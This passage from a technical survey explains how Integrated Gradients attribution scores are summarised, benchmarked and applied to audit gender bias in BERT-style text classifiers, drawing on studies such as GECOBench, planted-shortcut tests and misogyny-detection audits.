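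Adding up absolute scores over a collection mixes strength with frequency. If "she" occurs 1,000 times and scores 0.05 each time, its total is 50, while "waitress", occurring five times with a score of 0.8, has a total of only 4. *TopEx* (2023), a method for comparing models, therefore includes a weight that can remove the effect of frequency. The total is better for finding which word matters most across the collection, and the mean is better for judging how much a word matters where it occurs.

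The mean score of "she" depends on how the scores are averaged. Suppose one biography contains 20 occurrences of the word, each scoring −0.05, and another contains one occurrence scoring −0.8. The mean over all occurrences is −0.09. Averaging within each biography first gives −0.425, and averaging the two biographies' totals gives −0.9. The last figure is the most useful for a question about applicants, because it weights each applicant equally and adds up the scores of repeated pronouns.

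Rare words cause a different problem. Keith, Rojas Castro and Padó (2024), in *Computational Analysis of Gender Depiction in the Comedias of Calderón*, trained a BERT model to predict whether characters in 109 Spanish plays are male or female from their lines. Before training, they masked 751 character names and every word that occurs in only one play, so that the model could not learn, for instance, that only a certain man addresses a certain character. They then averaged each token's IG scores over the validation texts and listed the 20 most masculine and the 20 most feminine tokens. Of these 40 tokens, 27 occurred once and eight occurred twice.

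Several of the listed words make sense, such as "soldado" (soldier) and "amigas" (female friends). But the most masculine token was "nosotras", the feminine form of "we". Keith and colleagues traced this to a female character whom the training data labelled as male. The model still correctly classified seven of the eight characters who used the word in the validation texts. So an extreme average can come from one bad label and have little effect on the predictions.

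An auditor can't mask names and rare words in the same way, because retraining on masked texts produces a different classifier from the one under audit. Excluding rare words from the summary is safer. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde required a word to occur at least ten times and to appear in an average of at least five transcripts per training run. But they trained five models on the same data and pooled the scores, so their counts include every spoken word five times. "Something", third on their list of words that point towards dementia, has 25 occurrences in the table but only five in the transcripts. A threshold should count each occurrence in the texts only once.

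### Class keywords and retraining

Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, presented an early method for turning IG scores into keywords for whole classes. They trained XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, to sort nearly 39,000 web texts into eight types, such as "how-to" and "opinion". For the correct predictions on validation texts, they proceeded as follows:

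1. Add up each token's embedding scores and divide all token scores in a text by their L2 norm.
2. Give a split word the score of its highest-scoring piece.
3. Keep the 20 highest-scoring words in each text.
4. Average these scores for each word and class.
5. Repeat everything 100 times, with a new random split of the data and a newly trained classifier, and keep only words selected in more than 60% of the runs.

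*Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account and shows how much the last step matters. Without it, the top ten keywords for informational texts included "lollies", "verdant" and "forebears", and each of the ten appeared in only one to three of the 100 runs. "Abstract", which appeared in 98 runs, ranked 45th. Collecting 100 stable keywords for a class meant going down to rank 22,940 on average. Yet the classifiers' accuracy on informational texts hardly varied between runs. Stable keywords from a simpler linear classifier appeared in 92% of its runs on average, compared with 74% for XLM-R with IG.

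Repeated training is worth copying in a gender audit, but some other steps are not. Keeping only the 20 highest scores discards negative evidence, so a "she" that consistently lowers the "surgeon" logit would never become a keyword. The filter also inflates averages. For example, a word that scores 0.6 in one text and zero in 99 others has an average of 0.6 after filtering. Taking the highest-scoring piece of a split word can also lose the piece that marks gender, such as the "ess" in "stewardess".

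If the auditor can't retrain the classifier, as with a finished commercial product, the scores apply only to that model. That is enough for deciding whether to use the product, but not for making general claims about similar models.

### Why raw scores don't compare between tasks

Suppose an auditor trains one classifier to predict occupation and another to predict gender from the same biographies. "She" has a mean absolute score of 0.1 for occupation and 2.0 for gender. Several differences besides reliance on the word could produce this gap, so the gender classifier does not necessarily rely on "she" twenty times as much.

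The most obvious problem with comparing scores between tasks is that the classifiers' logits may differ in scale. Doubling all of a classifier's logits leaves every predicted class unchanged but doubles every IG score. A more confident classifier will therefore tend to have larger scores, and it may be more confident only because it trained for longer.

The number of classes matters because it affects what a single logit means. If "she" scores +1 on the "female" logit and −1 on the "male" logit, its score is 1 or 2 depending on whether the auditor explains one logit or the difference. A common unit for any number of classes is the log-odds of class $c$ against all the others:

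$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = z_c - \log\sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. This makes the unit the same in both tasks, but one classifier may still be more confident than the other.

Using the same biographies for both tasks removes most differences in text length and word frequency. Some can remain, because one model may cut off long texts earlier, or its training data may contain "she" less often. The differences are much larger when the tasks use different text collections. Aghababaei and colleagues found that the model's output for the baseline changed with the number of tokens. By completeness, the scores add up to the output for the text minus the output for the baseline, so two texts of different lengths can have different score totals even if their outputs are equal. Three psychologists who checked the highlighted words also found them less reliable in longer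 texts.

Average scores are a poor way to compare models, even within a single task. Wang and colleagues took seven versions of each BERT-type model and four versions of each larger language model, most of them trained or prompted to be less biased. They tried to rank the versions by fairness, using the mean absolute reliance score on validation comments, and compared this ranking with how much swapping the group words changed predictions on test comments. None of the 16 variants of attribution methods, including IG, consistently did as well as simply measuring the effect of swaps on the validation comments. They suggest that debiasing changes how a model behaves and thereby its attributions, so comparing scores within one model is more reliable. Two models for different tasks usually differ even more than two versions of the same model.

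A word can also score highly in two tasks for different reasons. Aghababaei and colleagues trained classifiers on 336 women's stories about verbal aggression, using six labels for the same stories. "Boyfriend" and "sister" were among the top 20 words for both the aggressor's gender and the aggressor's relationship to the victim. "Sister" helps identify a family member whether or not the classifier uses gender. Less plausibly, "pizza" was a top word under five of the six labels, including fear and objectification. The researchers deliberately trained the models until they classified every story correctly, and set no stories aside for testing, so the models probably used "pizza" to recognise a few individual stories.

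Comparing keyword lists instead of scores avoids the problem of scale. Rönnqvist and colleagues define the distinctiveness of a class as the share of its keywords that no other class has:

$$D_c = \frac{\lvert K_c \setminus K_{\neg c}\rvert}{\lvert K_c\rvert}$$

$K_c$ is the set of keywords for class $c$ and $K_{\neg c}$ the set for all other classes. The average was 83% for the IG keywords. Coverage, the share of a class's keywords that occur in a typical text of that class, was only 10%. An auditor could apply the first formula to an occupation and a gender, to see how many of the keywords for "nurse" are also keywords for "female". But a shared keyword may have a very small score in one task and a very large one in the other.

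### Making the comparison fairer

The table lists six remedies and where each comes from. None of the studies above combines all six to compare gender words between tasks.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise scores within each text | Logit scale | Rönnqvist and colleagues use it; that it cancels the scale is arithmetic |
| Control words of matched frequency | Logit scale, noise, frequency | Arithmetic |
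| A gender-prediction model as positive control | A procedure that can't detect gender words | General experimental logic |
| Shuffled labels as negative control | Scores that don't depend on what the model learned | Sarpong and Commey recommend it |
| Resampling whole texts | Scores from one text resemble each other | Standard statistics |
| Comparing whole distributions | Different patterns with the same mean | Arithmetic |

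Multiplying all scores in a text by the same positive number doesn't change the share $S$, the ranks or the scores divided by their L2 norm. Normalising therefore solves the scale problem, but normalised scores measure how much a word contributes relative to the other words, rather than how much it contributes in total. If a text has many strong cues for occupation and few for gender, "she" can have a smaller share in the occupation task even if its raw score is the same in both tasks. Wang and colleagues found that raw scores worked better than normalised ones within a single model, so the auditor should report both. Dividing by the total of the signed scores is a bad idea because positive and negative scores can nearly cancel. With scores of −0.8, +0.5 and +0.31, the total is 0.01, so the −0.8 becomes −80.

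Dividing the mean absolute score of a gender word by that of comparable neutral words, used as controls, cancels the scale of the scores and some of the noise. If "she" scores 0.10 for occupation and its controls score 0.08, the ratio is 1.25. If the figures for gender are 2.0 and 0.2, the ratio is 10. The controls should match the gender words in frequency and in how many pieces the tokeniser splits them into. Matches are easy to find for "waitress", but few words are as common as "she", and most of those are words like "and" or "in", which carry little information. For pronouns, the ratio therefore mainly shows whether the scores rise above the level of uninformative words.

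A gender-prediction model should rely heavily on gender words, so it is a good test of the procedure. If gender words don't stand out in its scores, there may be a problem with the baseline or with how the scores were summarised. The model could also be using first names, in which case "she" may correctly score low. Removing the names before training gives a cleaner test. If gender words do stand out, this shows only that the procedure can detect strong reliance, and it might still miss a weak effect of gender words on occupation predictions.

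For the negative control, the auditor randomly reassigns the occupations among the training biographies, trains a new classifier, and scores texts it hasn't seen. Any pattern that still appears can't come from a real link between words and occupations. Sarpong and Commey consider such checks necessary but not sufficient. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde ran one on a related analysis, in which small classifiers predicted the diagnosis from BERT's internal vectors. Shuffling the diagnoses reduced an accuracy measure from 0.80 to 0.47, close to the level expected from guessing. They did not repeat the check for the IG scores. In a gender audit, a classifier trained on shuffled labels may give nearly constant logits, which makes all its raw scores small, so the auditor should compare normalised scores too.

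The auditor can estimate how uncertain a summary is by resampling the biographies. This means drawing biographies at random with replacement, as many as the original set contains, recomputing the summary, and repeating the process at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval. Drawing single pronouns instead would make the interval too narrow, since pronouns in the same biography tend to have similar scores. With 100 biographies of ten pronouns each and a correlation of 0.5 within a biography, the 1,000 scores contain about as much information as $1000/(1 + 9 \times 0.5) \approx 182$ independent ones. If two tasks share the same biographies, each draw should use the same selection for both. Resampling biographies does not measure variation between training runs, which can be larger than the effect itself. For "cookies" in the dementia study, the mean was 0.113 and the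 standard deviation over five runs was 0.191.

The auditor can also plot the normalised scores of "she" for each task and compare their percentiles. A small negative score in every surgeon's biography can give the same mean as a large negative score in a tenth of them, but in the second case only a minority of applicants are affected.

### What an audit report should state

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution scores. They do not present it as an agreed standard. The right-hand column adapts it to gender-related words.

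| Item | What to state in a gender audit |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The classifier, its training data, the logit or difference explained, and whether results concern single texts or averages |
| Features and display | Tokens or words, how pieces were combined, and whether scores are signed, absolute, normalised or cut off |
| Baseline | Zero, padding, mask or average embedding, and which markers stayed fixed |
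| Meaning of absence | What takes the place of a missing word |
| Path | Straight line or other route, and number of steps |
| Axioms | Which ones hold, including whether completeness survives the summary |
| Approximation and randomness | The completeness gap, random seeds and number of training runs |
| Sanity checks | Results with shuffled labels or randomised model weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each |
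| Known failure modes | For example, several pronouns sharing credit, or proxy words outside the list |

They also suggest an order for investigating a disagreement between two methods. Researchers should first check that both explain the same output and use the same units of text, then compare the baselines and the treatment of missing words, and then measure the approximation error. They should call the disagreement real only if all of these match. In the dementia study, IG and a version of SHAP agreed on the direction of only 11 of 20 top words, and "cookies" pointed towards dementia under one method and away from it under the other. But the IG averages came from five trained models and the SHAP averages from one, so part of the disagreement may be due to training.

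The checklist mainly covers explanations of individual inputs, so an audit that averages scores should also report the full list of gender words, how many times each occurs and in how many texts, and the order of operations, such as whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. It should also give results for each class and an interval computed by resampling the texts. An invented example is: "The total score of female pronouns for 'surgeon' relative to 'physician' averaged −0.9 per biography (95% interval −1.1 to −0.7; 400 biographies, 2,600 pronouns, five training runs)."

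## Experiments in which the important words are known in advance

An audit can report every setting and still be wrong if the scores don't reflect what the classifier does. Nobody knows how much "she" contributes to the predictions of a transformer trained on ordinary biographies, so there is nothing to check the word's score against. Researchers therefore arrange texts so that only certain words can predict the label, train a classifier until it predicts the label well, and check whether IG gives those words the highest scores.

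### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a version of this design for text. A shortcut is a simple rule that predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with the task. They cite film-review classifiers that largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

They planted their own shortcuts in short film-review sentences, full-length film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. To each collection they added 20% more texts, copied from the collection, with invented tokens inserted at random places. The label of these extra texts depended only on the invented tokens, under one of three rules:

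- One token: "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" have this meaning only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first gives the label.

Classifiers trained on the mixed data correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new texts containing a shortcut, while those trained on the original data correctly labelled 50% of the same texts, which is no better than guessing. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the predictions of the classifiers trained on the mixed data.

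The table shows the precision of several methods on BERT classifiers. Precision is the share of planted tokens that a method ranks at the top (in first place for one token, in the first two places for a pair). IG explains the logit here. The gradient norm is the L2 norm of the plain gradient with respect to a token's embedding. Random scores had a precision of at most 0.10.

| Texts and shortcut | IG, zero | IG, padding | IG, mask | LIME | Gradient norm |
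|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews, one token | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Short reviews, token in context | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Short reviews, ordered pair | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Long reviews, one token | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Long reviews, token in context | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Long reviews, ordered pair | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
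| Comments, one token | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Comments, token in context | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Comments, ordered pair | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The mask token was at least as good as the other two baselines in eight of the nine tests, which supports Enguehard's side of the dispute over baselines. Explaining the probability instead of the logit made IG worse. For a single token in the comments, precision with the mask baseline fell from 0.69 to 0.27. This drop is better evidence for preferring logits in text classifiers than the image benchmark mentioned earlier.

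The poor results with the zero baseline probably have a technical cause. To two decimals, they are identical to the results of gradient times input, a cruder method that multiplies the gradient at the text itself by the embedding. They are also the same for logits and probabilities, and for 100 and 1,000 steps. All of this would follow if the software moved the finished vectors towards zero just before layer normalisation, the mistake described earlier. The output would then be constant along the line, $F(\alpha x) = F(x)$, and differentiating both sides gives

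$$\nabla F(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\nabla F(x)$$

Every gradient on the line would be a multiple of the gradient at the text, so IG would rank the tokens in the same order as gradient times input. If this happened, the zero column is poor evidence about a baseline that sets only the word embeddings to zero.

Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for finding simple shortcuts in BERT, but the recommendation doesn't extend to LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a text word by word. On LSTMs, the gradient norm found the single planted token in only 37% of the comments, while IG with a zero baseline found it in all of them. Each result comes from one trained model, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

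IG's low precision on pairs may partly reflect how the test ranks tokens. The test puts the highest positive scores first, so a planted token with a large negative score ends up at the bottom. An auditor who sorted by absolute value would find that token near the top. The gradient norm avoids the problem because it is never negative.

### Sentences that differ only in their gender words

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024; journal version January 2026) used gender words as the known answer. They collected 1,610 sentences about human characters from Wikipedia articles on classic books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. The classifier has to identify the version it is given. In one dataset they changed all the gender words, and in the other only those that refer to the subject of the sentence.

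| Version | All gender words changed | Only the subject's words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Female | She touches the heart of her Aunt. | She touches the heart of her Aunt. |
| Male | He touches the heart of his Uncle. | He touches the heart of his Aunt. |
| Non-binary | They touch the heart of their Parent's Sibling. | They touch the heart of their Aunt. |

"Heart" occurs equally often in all three versions, so it can't help predict the label. Each dataset has 4,830 sentences, 966 of them for testing. Four people checked every sentence by hand because GPT-4 had been inconsistent at identifying names and gender words.

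Wilming and colleagues compared six models. Five are versions of BERT that differ in which parts the researchers trained for this task. They trained the sixth, a small model with a single attention layer, from scratch so that it could not contain stereotypes learned from other texts.

| Model | Parts trained for the task | Accuracy, all words changed | Accuracy, subject only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ZS | None | 65.2% | 56.6% |
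| BERT-C | Final classifier | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| BERT-CE | Final classifier; embeddings from scratch | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| BERT-CEf | Final classifier; existing embeddings adjusted | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| BERT-CEfAf | Final classifier; existing embeddings and attention layers adjusted | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| OLA-CEA | Small model, everything from scratch | 99.5% | 85.1% |

They measured the attributions by mass accuracy, the share of the total attribution that falls on the words in the answer key:

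$$\mathrm{MA} = \sum_j s_j h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is in the key and 0 otherwise. The scores $s_j$ are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, which removes their signs. If the two key words in a four-word sentence score 0.9 and 0, and the other two words score 0 and 0.1, the mass accuracy is 0.9. The measure deliberately doesn't penalize a method for ignoring some of the key words, because a classifier needs only one of several gender words to get the label right.

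On the subject-only sentences, most methods had a mass accuracy below 0.25. On the sentences in which all the gender words had been changed, many methods scored above 0.25. Part of this difference arises because the average mass accuracy of random scores equals the share of the sentence's words that are in the key. For "She touches the heart of her Aunt", that share is 2/7 (0.29) in the subject-only dataset and 3/7 (0.43) in the other.

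IG consistently did better than random scores on all the BERT models and both datasets, and it was the best of the eight attribution methods in this comparison. LIME and Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, also did well. None of them matched the covariance between a word's tf-idf value and the label, a simple statistic that ignores the classifier. Covariance does well because it measures association with the label, and the answer key consists of the words associated with the label.

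Nearly all methods did better on the small model than on BERT. On the small model, gradient times input came close to the covariance statistic and outperformed IG, so IG's lead doesn't extend to every architecture.

The answer key may be incomplete. In an example of the data format, "Paul loves his dog", only "Paul" and "his" are marked as correct. But the non-binary version needs "love" instead of "loves", so the form of the verb also gives information about the label. If the key leaves out such verbs throughout, mass accuracy counts some correct attributions as errors.

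### What retraining the embeddings changed

When all the gender words were changed, mass accuracy was higher for BERT-CE and BERT-CEf, which have newly trained or adjusted embeddings, than for BERT-C, which keeps the original ones. Wilming and colleagues conclude that BERT's original embeddings contain a good deal of gender bias and that this bias affects the attributions.

That explanation may be right, but it doesn't fit BERT-CEfAf well. Training also adjusted this model's embeddings, yet its mass accuracy was lower than that of BERT-CE and BERT-CEf. One possible reason is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. It was 0.01 for BERT-CEf but only 0.000005 for BERT-CEfAf, so BERT-CEfAf's embeddings may hardly have changed.

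Another explanation doesn't involve stereotypes. With the attention layers frozen, training can separate the classes by moving the embeddings of "she", "he" and "they" further apart. IG multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the baseline, so these words could get a larger share of the attribution just because their embeddings had moved. Checking how the classifier responds to other words, before and after retraining, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

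### A stereotype in the model or an error in the method

Even for a single model, it is hard to interpret a high score on a word that isn't among the known important words. Wilming and colleagues discuss a sentence in which "she" makes dinner in the kitchen and "he" repairs a car outdoors. Suppose IG gives "kitchen" a high score for the female label. BERT may have learned to associate kitchens with women during pretraining and still use that association. Or the classifier may ignore "kitchen", and the score may be an error of IG. The researchers concede that developers can't tell from the attributions alone whether the model is biased or something else produced the scores.

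High accuracy doesn't show that a classifier uses only the words that determine the label, because it can respond slightly to "kitchen" and still get the label right thanks to "she". In one of the sample sentences, several methods gave some attribution even to the full stop. A gender stereotype is unlikely to explain this, though a transformer can use punctuation in ways a reader wouldn't expect.

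A high score for "kitchen" is a finding for an auditor if the model relies on a stereotype, but a false alarm if the method made an error. Replacing "kitchen" with a neutral word and measuring the change in output would test this directly, whereas mass accuracy only compares the scores with the key.

### Association with the label or use by the model

The list of important words also depends on a disputed definition of importance. Wilming and colleagues count a word as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, but an auditor usually wants to know which words the classifier uses. The two sets of words can differ because a classifier can use suppressor variables, which help it predict the label without being associated with it.

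Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a simple case. Let the label $z$ be either +1 or −1. The model receives two features:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The noise $\eta$ is unrelated to the label, so $x_2$ alone is useless for predicting it. But $x_1 - x_2 = z$, so a linear model with weights of 1 and −1 is always right. If $z = 1$ and $\eta = 2$, the features are 3 and 2. With a zero baseline, IG gives them scores of 3 and −2, which add up to the correct output of 1.

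In a more realistic version, the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise and $c$ is the correlation, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio 1 to $-c\,s_1/s_2$. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71 after scaling. The suppressor's weight is then slightly larger in magnitude than that of the only feature that carries information about the label.

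The same thing could happen in the subject-only sentences. In the invented example "He tells his Aunt about her debts," the aunt's "her" stays the same in all three versions, but a classifier that treats "her" as evidence for a female subject has to discount it. It can use "Aunt" to do this. "Aunt" is equally common in all the versions, so it isn't in the answer key, and mass accuracy counts its score as an error even though the classifier uses the word.

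A score of zero for "Aunt" is correct under the association standard but wrong under the use standard. Deletion tests don't resolve the dispute, because they also measure use. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues show that setting the suppressor's weight to zero or shuffling its values among the examples makes the predictions worse. They regard this as a flaw in such tests. In their analysis, by contrast, the covariance between the suppressor and the model's output is zero.

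For a gender audit, the better standard seems to be whether the model uses a word. If changing "she" changes an applicant's result, that matters even if "she" had no association with the label in the training data. The association standard better suits someone who wants to learn about the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* warns that changing a suppressor may not change the real-world outcome, even though it changes the model's output, so attribution scores can't answer causal questions about the world. Under the use standard, a mass accuracy of 0.25 doesn't mean that three quarters of the attribution is wrong, since some of the words not marked as important in advance may still affect the output.

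### Scores when there is nothing to find

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) generated texts of 20 tokens and labelled them at random, so no word could reliably predict the label. Some texts were random sequences of "table", "the" and full stops, some contained only full stops and commas, and some were shuffled sets of different punctuation marks. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a successor from 2024, ten times on each dataset. As expected, the classifiers did about as well as guessing.

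For each test text, Kamp and colleagues recorded the token with the highest score and its position. If position had no effect on a method's scores, the highest score would occur at every position equally often. They measured the departure from this even distribution on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. The table gives the position results for BERT.

| Method | Full stops and commas | Different punctuation marks |
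|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Gradient averaged along IG's line | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| IG (the average multiplied by the input) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.24 |

IG was less biased towards certain positions than the plain gradient, but more biased than the averaged gradient before multiplication, so the multiplication seems to add some of the bias. In ModernBERT, the averaged gradient was also biased towards particular tokens, and selected full stops more often than commas. Across all the methods, ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two of the three datasets, but more bias towards particular tokens on all three.

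Kamp and colleagues attribute the preferences mainly to the methods, because different methods produce different patterns on the same models, and the methods that differ most from the others tend to be the most biased. But a classifier trained on random labels may still use position. It may have learned a useless rule about the last token while memorising the training texts, and a high score for that token would then be correct. Looking only at the top token also hides the size of its score, since some token always ranks first, even if all the scores are tiny.

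Another experiment used sentences about cause and effect, where the classifiers had real signals such as "because" to learn from. Each text had three sentences, which appeared in all six possible orders, so each sentence came first, second and last equally often. BERT's top-scoring word still came from the last sentence slightly more often than from the others. In ModernBERT, the averaged gradient picked out verbs such as "made" and "change", but also punctuation and topic words such as "climate".

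Many comparisons between IG variants rely on comprehensiveness, but this metric could not show these preferences in the shuffled punctuation texts. It was close to zero for every method, because removing a token can barely lower the performance of a classifier that already performs at chance.

"She" and "he" often begin a sentence, so control words in a gender audit should match them in position as well as frequency. An auditor can also reorder the sentences of a biography and check whether a high score moves with "she" or stays at the word's old position. The classifier itself may respond to sentence order, so a change in the score isn't necessarily an error.

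### How far methods disagree

Different methods often rank the same words quite differently. Sarpong and Commey report that when Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean unrelated ones. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, a film-review classifier was given a sentence containing the name "eastwood". The name had the highest score in the sentence according to the gradient norm, the lowest according to LIME and gradient times input, and a middling one according to IG. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

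The disagreement between methods may look smaller if one compares phrases instead of tokens. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, found that methods systematically favour different classes of words, but that these differences even out over grammatical units. For example, in "her husband", one method might highlight "her" and another "husband". This is reassuring if the auditor only wants to find the relevant part of a text, but it doesn't help to decide whether the classifier responded to the pronoun or the noun.

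Benchmarks can also disagree, partly because they measure different things. Suppose a sentence has eight words, one of which is in the answer key, and a method gives that word 0.3 and each of the others 0.1. Its precision is 1 because the right word ranks first, but its mass accuracy is only 0.3. Gradient norms are never negative, so small values on many words can add up and lower mass accuracy. This may be one reason simple gradients did so well in the planted-shortcut tests on BERT while IG did better in *GECOBench*, although the tasks and the treatment of the gradients also differed.

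Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, since they can measure different things. The planted-shortcut tests give a firmer basis for judging whether a method is useful for finding shortcuts. If a token decided the prediction, a method that ranks it halfway down the list is of little use for this purpose, whatever axioms it satisfies.

### Shortcuts the auditor doesn't suspect

In all the tests described so far, the researchers knew which words to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined whether explanations would also alert someone who did not know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They trained some models to associate a planted signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) with one class. When the signal was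 added to images from other classes, these models had to predict the associated class more than 85% of the time. The normal models used for comparison had to do so less than 10% of the time.

The attribution methods, which included IG, could reveal a tag or stripes when the researchers knew what to look for and used images that contained the signal. They were less effective for the blurred background. On images without the signal, the explanations did not reliably distinguish models that had learned the shortcut from those that hadn't. The methods also highlighted the planted signal in models that didn't rely on it.

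In a separate study with 200 people, none of the explanations helped participants notice a shortcut they had not been told about. When participants had been told about the shortcut, only a method that tests for a named concept helped them. The gradient method in this study was SmoothGrad, not IG, so the results are only indirect evidence about IG.

These results may not carry over fully to text. A reader can recognise "waitress" in a list of high-scoring words more easily than a slight blur in a heatmap. Explicit gender words are also easier to check, because the auditor has a list of them and can choose texts that contain them. Proxy words are more like an unknown signal. If a classifier penalises the name of a women's college, an auditor who scores only CVs without that name won't find the problem. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions on inputs that contain the suspected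 signal, and for the class associated with it. This makes sense for text as well.

IG can produce false alarms even though it satisfies the dummy axiom, because the axiom guarantees a score of zero only for features that the model never responds to. A classifier may ignore "she" in real biographies but respond to it at the unnatural points between the baseline and the text. In that case, "she" will usually have a nonzero score.

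*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes a measure for comparing all kinds of explanation methods on this task. Even if a measure finds a difference between two models' explanations, an auditor with only one classifier still has to recognise the problem without a clean model for comparison.

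### From planted words to natural text

The planted tokens of Bastings and colleagues were new to the vocabulary, so the classifier learned what they meant only from the planted rule. But "she" already has a meaning from BERT's earlier training, and its embedding reflects the many contexts in which it occurs. *GECOBench* is more realistic because it uses real gender words, but these words still decide the label. In a biography, gender may only slightly shift the odds between "surgeon" and "physician", which depend mostly on surgical terms.

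Natural texts also repeat the same information, and IG divides the credit among the repetitions. A method that finds a single planted token almost every time may therefore miss the pronouns in a long biography. The tests with two tokens address this problem only slightly, because their tokens work together, whereas one pronoun can give the same information as another.

Precision and mass accuracy also do little to test whether the size and direction of the scores are correct. A method could rank "she" first in every text and still overstate its effect on the logit by a factor of three. An audit that reports an average score of −0.9 therefore needs evidence for that number as well as for the ranking.

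An auditor could adapt the planted-shortcut design to measure how sensitive IG is to weak effects. The auditor would take biographies of surgeons and physicians, edit the pronouns so that they agree with the label in 50%, 55%, 60% or 80% of the training texts, and train a classifier on each set. In the 50% set, the pronouns alone carry no information about the label. Swapping the pronouns in new texts would show how strongly each classifier depends on them. The auditor could use this to find the weakest dependence at which the pronouns' IG scores rise clearly above those of the control words. First names and proxy words would have to stay the same across the sets, because otherwise the classifier could learn gender from them instead.

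## What audits of trained classifiers have reported

Researchers who audit a classifier trained for a real task don't know in advance which words it relies on, so they can only check IG's scores indirectly, for example by deleting words, asking people which words they would have highlighted, or retraining the classifier without the suspicious words. Most audits that have applied IG to gender words concern online abuse, stereotypes and hiring.

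### Misogyny in English and Italian tweets

In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) trained one BERT classifier on 4,000 English tweets and another on 5,000 Italian ones. They compared the plain gradient, IG, SHAP and sampling-and-occlusion (SOC), which masks a word and averages the effect over varied surrounding words. For IG they used the Captum library's default settings, a zero baseline and 50 steps. They rescaled the scores in each text so that the absolute values add up to 1. A positive score means the word counts towards the label "misogynous".

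The table compares some of the word scores with how much the predicted probability of misogyny changed, in percentage points, when the researchers erased each word.

| Text | Word | Change when erased | IG | SHAP | SOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are a smart woman | woman | −47.6 | −0.20 | +0.78 | +0.52 |
| Ann is in the kitchen | Ann | −40.4 | −0.15 | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| Ann is in the kitchen | kitchen | −24.3 | −0.22 | +0.27 | +0.07 |
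| David is in the kitchen | David | −1.0 | −0.36 | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| A vulgar insult to a boy | boy | +0.8 | −0.60 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| An Italian remark that opens with a curse | first word of the curse | +94.7 | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.56 |

The English classifier wrongly labelled "You are a smart woman" as misogynous, and the erasure test shows that "woman" was the reason. (Toxicity classifiers have reacted similarly to "gay".) SHAP and SOC gave "woman" by far the highest score in the sentence, but IG gave it a negative score, so an auditor using only IG would have missed the problem. IG also missed "Ann" and "kitchen" in another sentence that the classifier wrongly labelled as misogynous.

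Attanasio and colleagues found IG's scores sensible in the last three rows, but only the Italian example is convincing. The curse in that sentence is a common interjection that isn't aimed at women, though the rest of the sentence is a vulgar remark about a woman. The classifier gave the sentence a 3% probability of being misogynous. Erasing the first word of the curse raised this by 94.7 percentage points, and erasing the second by 79.7. IG gave the first word its largest absolute score in the sentence. IG's strongly negative score for "boy" fits the expectation that an insult to a boy isn't misogynous, but erasing the word hardly changed the classifier's output. Erasing "David" also made little difference, so all three methods in the table overstated the name's effect.

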